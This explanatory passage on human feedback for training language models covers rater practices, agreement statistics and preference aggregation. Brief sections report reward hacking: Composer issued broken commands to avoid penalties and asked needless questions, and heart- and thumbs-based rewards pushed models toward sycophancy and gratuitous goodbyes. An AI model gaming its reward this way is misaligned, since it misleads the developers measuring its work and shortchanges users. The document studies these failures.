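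An earlier study had success with one-word ratings but not with free-form comments. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) put one of five fixed words, from "Excellent" to "Horrible", in front of each training example. The resulting summaries were as good as those from ordinary reinforcement learning, with about a fifth of the training data. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote longer comments in its own words, the trained model did no better than the starting model.

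Comments can also help reinforcement learning when every answer to a prompt fails. Huang and colleagues showed the policy its failed answers with a critique of each, and asked for improved versions. If the whole group had failed, one successful revision replaced a failed answer in the training data. Their method matched the final results of the comparison reward in fewer than half as many training steps. Its averages were 50.2 and 69.3, compared with 40.9 and 67.1 for the best alternatives. Nearly half of the larger gain comes from a single measure, a win rate corrected for length. AI supplied both the critiques and the final scores.

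### Asking for a rewrite

When a rater rewrites an answer, the rewrite can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. The original and the rewrite also form a preference pair. This pair is unusually informative if the rater changed only one sentence, because that change must explain the preference.

Nie and colleagues asked raters for a rewrite when both answers broke a character's instructions, such as those on tone or personality. The rate of such violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions of the model. They credit the raters' labels and edits for the drop, although much else changed between versions.

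Rewriting is slow, and the result cannot be better than the rater's own writing. Raters may also replace good phrasing with their personal style. If they change the whole letter, comparing the original with the rewrite no longer shows which change mattered.

### Signals from ordinary users

Users know what they wanted from an answer, while paid raters have to guess. Users' reactions also cost the developer almost nothing to collect. Several companies trained on these reactions in 2025 and 2026 and published some of the results.

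Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a message, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers would get one. Any answer without a heart counted as a negative example, though many users may never use hearts. The predictions were good for comparing models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

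Using the predictions as a reward was riskier. The team combined them with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried two weights for the predictions. The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% in a live test and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. The larger weight raised hearts by 28%, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages, and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The policy became more cheerful. It also started saying goodbye for no reason, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

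Thumbs have similar problems. Nie and colleagues found that users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question and usually save it for the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions, which would put the second answer to the loan request at a disadvantage. Thumbs also cluster around the pleasantries at the end of a chat, which encourages sycophancy (endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong). Thumbs-up data contributed to sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Nie and colleagues stopped using predicted thumbs as a direct reward and used them only to help select answers for fine-tuning.

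Code editors get a reaction to almost every suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion has a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. The model should therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40%, the expected reward is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so it should show nothing.

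The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion depends on more than its quality. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), the acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 15.4% when the system waited before showing a suggestion, and to 18.6% when it adapted the delay to the programmer. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) found that the best predictor of acceptance was how often the programmer had accepted recent suggestions. A rejection may therefore reflect bad timing or a programmer who dislikes interruptions.

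Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can turn users' reactions into rewards and release an updated model about every five hours. In a live test, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's rewards discouraged questions and Cursor's encouraged too many, so neither measured whether a question was useful.

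A user's edits are more informative than a Tab press. At Tencent Cloud, Dong and colleagues recorded the code programmers ended up with where the model had made a suggestion. A second model trimmed this code to a suitable length, and the team trained the completion model to produce it directly, without a reward. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method relies on users being responsible for the result and editing it where the developer can see the changes. If someone pastes the letter into an email and deletes the sentence about the job there, the developer has no record of the edit.

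### Which prompts, and whose answers

Feedback is most useful on prompts where the policy's answers differ in quality. Nie and colleagues first tried to find difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average reward. But their reward model gave lower scores to long conversations in general, so this method overrepresented role-play and romance prompts by a factor of four. They switched to prompts whose answers received widely different scores. They also removed near-duplicates, reserved at least 10% of the sample for opening messages, and capped each character's share at 3%.

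In a live test by Nie and colleagues, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version did better than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. It scored higher on both of Meta's measures of engagement, by 10.6% for depth and 1.6% for breadth. Engagement isn't the same as quality, but the result suggests that prompts should match what users currently ask. The prompts also include earlier turns of the conversation, and the policy can pick up bad habits from them. During one training run, emoji use more than doubled because the policy copied its own earlier messages, even though the reward model's inputs contained no emoji.

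The answers that people judge should also be on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model. If the model already writes polite letters but still invents reasons, comparisons of early, rude letters can't teach it to stop. Lambert notes that developers often settle for answers from closely related models. On-policy answers are easier to get from live products. Cursor, for example, needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab model and collect reactions to it.

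Old judgements can quickly become less useful. One of Meta's reward models matched raters' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from the latest batch it had trained on, but in only 56% to 58% from the next three batches. Guessing would give 50%. Changes in the product and its users may explain part of the drop.

### Matching the form to the task

The form of feedback should suit both the task and what people can reliably say about it:

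| Task | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | Choice between two | Readers can pick a favourite more easily than they can explain it. |
| Short summaries of one article | Ranking of several | The answers are quick to read, and each ranking gives many pairs. |
| Tracking the quality of advice over several months | Score on a scale | A choice shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. Raters need shared examples of each score. |
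| Customer service replies with known faults | Yes or no on named qualities | The developer knows what to look for and can see which fault lowered the reward. |
| Research plan | Written criticism | One plan can have several separate faults, and a score would hide them. |
| Letter in a particular person's voice | Rewrite | Showing the right tone is easier than describing it. |
| Code completion | Acceptance, rejection and later edits | Users react to almost every suggestion and often correct it on the spot. |
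| General chat | Choices by raters, with users' thumbs and hearts as a check | Users' reactions show what people like but are easy to exploit as a reward. |

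## Hiring, instructing and checking the raters

Most raters are contractors who judge answers to other people's requests, sometimes without knowing whose model they are rating. Developers publish little about this work, so much of the recent evidence comes from leaked documents and from raters who spoke anonymously to reporters.

### Inside Project Lily

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes one such job in detail. The report, for the technology news site 404 Media, draws on instruction guides, workplace chats and real prompts. Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for work in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and then does three things:

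1. The rater reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. The rater summarises what the user seems to be asking for.
3. The rater scores and criticises several answers that ChatGPT generated for that prompt.

The summary probably helps with checking because it can reveal misunderstandings that a score can't. For example, a rater might give a letter a low score because they think the user wants advice on whether to lend the brother money, when the user has already decided and wants the letter.

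One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), raters also look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and phrasing typical of AI. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim to know what an experience is like or offer a tip "as a chef". Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, so Project Lily mostly measures whether an answer fits the request and how it sounds.

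One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often clashed. Changing rules also cause a problem for training. If the rules change to favor less warmth, the same letter might get a 5 in July and a 3 in September, and a reward model trained on both months' ratings would learn to score it somewhere in between.

Raters don't see usernames. They sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT before, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information. OpenAI warns in its description of the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers, especially in short texts. Under the guide, raters also have to escalate tasks that contain personal information. Even a perfect filter could delete the brother's name but would have to leave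 in the debt and the quarrel, because a rater can't judge the letter without reading about them.

Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep their contents private, which suggests that their writers didn't expect a human to read them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review, and that OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that consumer ChatGPT plans allow training on conversations unless the user opts out.

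Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but allows some access for personalisation projects. Constantin argues that removing names doesn't end a company's legal duties in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual reader could identify them.

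### Crowd workers and specialists

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. By 2026 a single project for OpenAI could involve more than ten thousand, according to an internal document reported by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Several of these contractors work through Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

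Raters fall roughly into two groups. Crowd workers do short tasks that need general skills, such as choosing the clearer of two summaries. Specialists judge answers in their own profession, or write the criteria for judging them. Which group a developer needs depends on which mistakes the raters need to catch. Any careful adult can notice that the letter to the brother invents a job loss. A crowd worker can judge the tone of advice about chest pain but may not notice that it leaves out a warning sign. Specialists cost more, so the same budget buys fewer judgements.

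Pay varies widely. Project Lily reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, but some contractors earn far more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates. These contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and one expected never to earn as much again.

Many others earn little. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyan workers who train and moderate AI systems are underpaid, and that some have joined the Data Labelers Association to fight for better treatment. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), from the news agency AFP, describes similar conditions. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, also lists low wages, along with unpaid training, time pressure and unclear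 standards for evaluating their work. A union has an interest in publicising complaints, but a developer who wants careful judgements would also worry about time pressure and unclear standards.

Better-paid work can be just as insecure. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in 2026, describes a former journalist and content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She found Mercor through another company's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewed her, and Mercor then offered her work on condition that she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of the criteria that made those answers ideal. Managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client". The project stopped two days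 after she started, and a manager announced its cancellation a few days later.

Her next project involved rating real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The offer arrived on a Sunday, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Because her first job had ended so suddenly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A developer cannot tell from an ordinary preference pair whether the rater made the choice in the first or last hour of such a session.

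Her background is common, though her experience may not be typical. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this work alongside full-time jobs. Google's raters also include specialists. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian investigation that found thousands of people working through outside contractors to check answers on subjects from medicine to astrophysics.

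### From guidelines to reviewers

Raters need instructions, practice and checks to judge consistently, and developers usually start with a written guide. Nathan Lambert's online book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes detailed guides that set out priorities and difficult cases. The developer and the data company agree on these guides before work begins.

The priorities raters are given can decide which answer they choose. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater following the first instruction might choose the finished letter to the brother despite the invented job loss, but the same rater could reasonably choose the answer that asks questions when following the second.

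Developers also have to decide who rates a conversation. Someone who has been arguing for a view may favour the reply that agrees with it. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether somebody else should do the rating. A separate rater might reduce sycophancy, but makes live conversations difficult, because the conversation can't continue until the rater has chosen a reply.

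Applicants then do trial tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared applicants' rankings with the researchers' own, looking for roughly 75% agreement. They also checked whether applicants could recognise sensitive content and write good answers to delicate prompts. This kind of screening removes careless applicants, but it also selects people whose taste resembles the researchers'.

Raters who pass still need time to learn the work. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a data company delivers a batch of comparisons every week for six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, when the developer reads the batches, clarifies instructions that raters have misunderstood, and expects to throw away more data than in later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model. Lambert warns that this process often goes wrong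 for inexperienced teams, who may pay for comparisons of answers from a model they no longer trust.

During the main collection, developers can check a rater's consistency by showing them the same two answers again a few days later, with their positions swapped. Someone who clicks at random will repeat the earlier choice about half the time, and has only a 2% chance of repeating it on 15 or more of 20 pairs. Honest raters sometimes change their minds too, especially between two good letters, so developers need to know roughly how consistent careful raters are.

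A rater can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by always picking the longer answer. Developers can therefore also include pairs with a known answer. If the task is to write a letter refusing a loan, one letter might refuse it and the other accidentally agree to it. These pairs catch raters who ignore the content. But they are nearly always easy, because everyone has to accept the known answer. A rater who does well on them may still be poor at telling a good letter from a very good one.

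Some contractors review the work of others. OpenAI's documents contain separate rules for these reviewers, and Katya's finished tasks also went to other workers for review. A reviewer can read the written criticism as well as the score, and send back work if the rater misunderstood the request. But if reviewers treat every unusual rating as a mistake, raters may start predicting what the reviewer would choose instead of giving their own view.

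### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement, plus or minus 1.5 points, among the raters who produced their training data. A second group, who had taken no screening test and labelled none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

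Raw agreement includes luck. Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all choices between two answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick left on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick right on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If labels are evenly split, the 73% agreement in the InstructGPT study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

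The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the raters are instead checking answers for sycophancy, and each says yes to only 10% of them. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The two raters almost never pick out the same answers as sycophantic, but raw agreement alone would make them look reliable.

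With some strong assumptions, agreement also gives an estimate of accuracy. Assume that one answer in every pair really is better, that each rater finds it with the same probability *p*, and that the raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73

This gives *p* ≈ 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

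0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 ≈ 0.93

A majority of three therefore reaches about 93%, and a majority of five about 97%. Developers often can't afford that many raters, and Ouyang and colleagues used only one for most comparisons because of the cost. A reward model can partly make up for having a single rater, because it learns from many similar pairs and errors in different directions tend to cancel out.

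The equation has a second solution, *p* ≈ 0.16, because two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Nobody expects raters to be that bad across all tasks, but they could be on a particular kind of answer, and their agreement rate would be just as high.

### When raters share their errors

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Raters read the same guide and the same two answers, so whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. The estimates change a great deal once this is taken into account. All three cases below produce 73% agreement between two raters:

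| What happens | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and every pair is equally hard | 84% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| Everyone is wrong on 10% of pairs, and errors on the rest are independent | 73% | 82% | 90% |
| Everyone is right on 46% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the second case, raters might share errors because some answers confidently state an invented fact. Hiring more raters removes the independent errors but not the shared ones. In the third case, extra votes don't help because nobody has any information to add on the hard pairs. The calculation is also limited for open-ended tasks, where two people may prefer different letters because they value different things, without either making an error.

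Better instructions can correct some shared errors, such as overlooking invented facts. Others might come from raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that long periods of stressful or distressing work could change which answers raters prefer. They call this a rater state shift, with "state" covering a rater's mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions. It differs from sycophancy because the preferred answer need not agree with the user's beliefs.

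Suppose the user asking about the brother is upset, and a rater has to choose between a reply that offers immediate comfort and one that asks what happened to the last loan. Rested raters choose the question 62% of the time, and strained raters 38%. If strained raters make 40% of the judgements, the question wins 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 38% ≈ 52% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the two replies about equally. If they make 60% of the judgements, the question wins less than 48%, and the reward model learns to score the comforting reply higher. Collecting more data from the same workforce would only reinforce this result.

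Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish two effects of strain on raters' judgements. Persistent strain that shifts judgements in one direction biases the average, even when each rater's state is independent of the others'. If raters also become strained at the same times, perhaps because they share a deadline, their judgements are correlated, so a thousand labels contain less information than a thousand independent ones. Checks based on agreement may miss both effects, because raters who have shifted together still agree.

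The paper shows mathematically that averaging would not remove such a bias, but it has no measurements of raters that would settle whether the bias exists. It proposes a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content, with much less from people who rank ordinary answers. They suggest that strain could carry over when workers move between the two kinds of task, or could come from distressing conversations in the ranking work itself.

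Their audit would look for traces of the bias in public models, such as replies that offer strong emotional validation very early and devote much of their length to it before giving any advice. They haven't shown yet that their measure of this pattern is reliable. Finding the pattern wouldn't establish its cause, since a guide that calls for warm replies could produce the same result.

Developers could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same pairs at the start and end of a long shift, or before and after a session of labelling harmful content. A consistent shift towards comforting replies would support the hypothesis, while choices that became less consistent in general would suggest ordinary tiredness. Public data sets rarely allow this test because they usually lack records of breaks, workload and what the rater had read earlier.

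### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Some raters use AI instead of their own judgement. In the second 404 Media report, Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost their positions for this. One said it happened "all the time". Another person shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work, and explained that they had "just needed a little boost". These individual accounts can't show how common the practice is. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches.

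In its documents, OpenAI tells contractors who review others' work to check for AI use by looking for repeated words, heavy use of the em dash and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and machine translation. They must judge the overall pattern and must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, so that the rater can't learn to hide it.

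Such signs can lead reviewers to accuse honest people. If 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers suspect 90% of those and 10% of the rest, they would suspect 90 raters who used AI and 90 who didn't. Cox's source said that when contractors post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but the contractors have no way to check.

Labels from an AI aren't always a problem. DeepSeek-AI used labels from an earlier model, but it knew which model had made them and could test that model for bias. If raters secretly paste answers into a chatbot, the developer pays for human judgement without knowing which labels are human. Worse, raters who use the same chatbot will tend to agree, so a system that measures quality by agreement could rank them among its best workers.

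A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either ignored the results and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and they doubted that their choices made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The accuracy estimate gives a rough idea of the damage. If honest raters are right 84% of the time, an equally able saboteur who always picks the answer they think is worse is right 16% of the time. Together, one honest rater and one saboteur are right half the time, so each saboteur cancels out an honest rater. If 5% of raters were saboteurs, the share of correct labels would fall from 84% to about 81%. If they chose at random instead, it would fall to about 82%.

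Repeated pairs would expose a rater who chooses at random, but not a saboteur who reliably picks the worse answer, because the saboteur's choices are consistent. Pairs with a known answer would expose both, unless the saboteur recognised them as tests and answered those honestly.

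## Handling disagreement between raters

Careful, honest raters still disagree about open-ended answers. In the loan example, one answer is a finished letter and the other asks about the last loan. A rater might choose the letter by mistake, because they overlooked the invented job loss. Two raters might read the guide differently, so that one takes "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked and the other takes it to mean helping the user decide well. Or they might understand the task the same way but prefer different answers, because one likes to act quickly and the other likes to think a problem through.

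Extra raters can outvote a careless mistake, and a clearer guide can settle what "helpful" means. But if people want different things, the developer has to decide whose preference the policy should follow. Developers who pool all the labels are also making this decision, though they may not notice.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as divisive if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the divisive pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair:

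| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. The user could have meant either.

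Errors explain a minority of the disagreements here, so it looks wrong to treat every dissenting label as noise. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters. Two answers can differ in length even when raters disagreed about them for another reason. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6).

### Telling the causes apart

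A developer can start by showing people the same pair of answers again to see whether they make the same choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked "much better", but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

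How often raters repeat their own choices gives a baseline for disagreement between them. A rater who picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time will make the same choice twice on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and two such raters with identical tastes will agree just as often. So if two such raters agree on 60% of pairs, most of their disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency, and only the gap between 60% and 68% needs another explanation.

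Sometimes people have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Rewording can also change a judgement. When people rated how harmful requests were, 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points between two wordings of the same request.

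Inconsistent raters can also shift the average. In the same harm data, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

Having raters repeat their ratings can't reveal that they have read the guide differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent. Asking raters for their reasons is more useful. If one rater writes "this is a letter I can send" and another writes "this makes the user think before refusing", the developer can specify which of these the task calls for and ask both raters again. If they agree this time, the guide caused the original disagreement.

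Comparing groups of raters can also help explain why they disagree. Careless mistakes shouldn't depend on a rater's country, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics explained almost none of their inconsistency. A consistent gap between countries therefore suggests that raters want different things or read the guide differently, perhaps because of how a word was translated.

| Test | Mistake | Unclear instructions | Different wishes |
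|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair days later | The choice often changes | The choice usually stays the same | The choice usually stays the same |
| Ask for a reason | The reason doesn't fit the answers | Raters describe different tasks | Raters describe the same task but value different things |
| Clarify the guide and ask again | Little changes | Raters move closer together | Raters still disagree |
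| Compare groups | Usually no pattern | The gap may follow language or training | The gap may follow country, age or experience |

A rater who makes the same mistake every time can still pass for one with different wishes.

### When the majority's choice does less good

Suppose the developer has ruled out mistakes and unclear instructions, and that 60% of the people who ask for help with such a letter have made up their minds. They gain 1 from answer A, the finished letter, and nothing from answer B, the questions. The other 40% are about to start a quarrel that they'll regret. They gain nothing from A and 3 from B.

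If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled choices scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so training the policy on that reward makes it write more finished letters. But A's average benefit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, half of B's, which is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

More comparisons wouldn't help. If the 40% gained only 0.1 from B, they would make the same choices, but B's average would be 0.04 and A would be the better answer. No method that uses only these choices can pick the better answer in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

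People don't always choose the answer that benefits them more, and this randomness can help pooled labels reflect how much each person benefits. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people choose with some randomness, but more reliably when more is at stake for them. At the simplest setting of its formula, the 60% of people who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, while the 40% who gain 3 from B choose A only 5% of the time. A then wins 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 46% of comparisons, so the pooled labels favour B even though most people prefer A. If people were five times as sensitive to the difference in gain, nearly all of them would pick their favourite and A's share would rise to about 60%.

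The example also assumes that one person's 3 is three times another person's 1, a comparison nobody knows how to measure well. A "much better" label provides some of this information, but people use such labels differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it favours people with the most extreme preferences.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

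Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons, without information about what kind of person made each choice, ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. This result applies to the usual training method, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model).

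With two answers, this is the same as majority rule, but the two methods can differ when there is a third. For example, answer C could be a clumsier version of the questions in B. From best to worst, the 60% would rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% would rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
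| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now gets the highest reward, although most people still prefer A to B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the Borda result:

1. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If they didn't, changing that answer's score would improve the fit.
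2. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score.
3. So the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

In the example, the fitted scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. The true rates are 40% and 100%. Both pairs of rates add up to 140%, so the model matches B's total even though it is wrong about each comparison.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases where, as a result, a simple reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

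The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a customer service reply, but it is a poor way to choose a short story, and critics say it rewards blandness. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 40% and A would come first.

The result also depends on which answers the developer collected. Including C changed the winner even though nobody likes it best, and adding a clumsier version of the finished letter would make A the winner again. Language models write many near-duplicates, so this could matter in practice. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

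Developers can change the voting rule without meaning to. If they replace the several labels on each pair with the majority label before training, the reward model ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, which puts A first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that imitate several voting rules, so developers can choose one deliberately.

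Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Gölz and colleagues divide the best achievable average benefit by the average the trained policy delivers, which gives 1.2/0.6 = 2 for the example with two answers. In the worst cases they construct, the ratio for RLHF grows exponentially as people's choices become more sensitive to how much they benefit. They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy, and its worst case is about as good as any method can achieve from one comparison per person. But it isn't better in every case. With the three answers above, it would always write the finished letter, A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others.

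Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the original result, are more optimistic about RLHF. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF produces a policy that is close to the best possible on average if people compare the kinds of answers the model writes before RLHF. If they compare other kinds, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is another reason to collect judgements of the model's own answers. Both results are mathematical, and neither measures how much real users gain or lose.

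### What people in different countries prefer

To study whose preferences a reward model learns, researchers need to know who made each choice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to several of 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

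Most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating this 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26. Participants' importance ratings were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers, so developers should ask people about specific answers as well as general principles.

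PRISM's participants all spoke English, and most were white. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers hand-picked three of the four from model-generated answers, so that some expressed traditional or secular values and others emphasised security or self-expression.

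The 21 language models tested lacked the wide variation found among people within every country. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Comparing such similar answers can reveal only some of what people prefer. For example, if someone wrote "I'm struggling with a loss" and wanted an answer that mentioned their faith, but the model offered four secular answers, their choice wouldn't show that preference.

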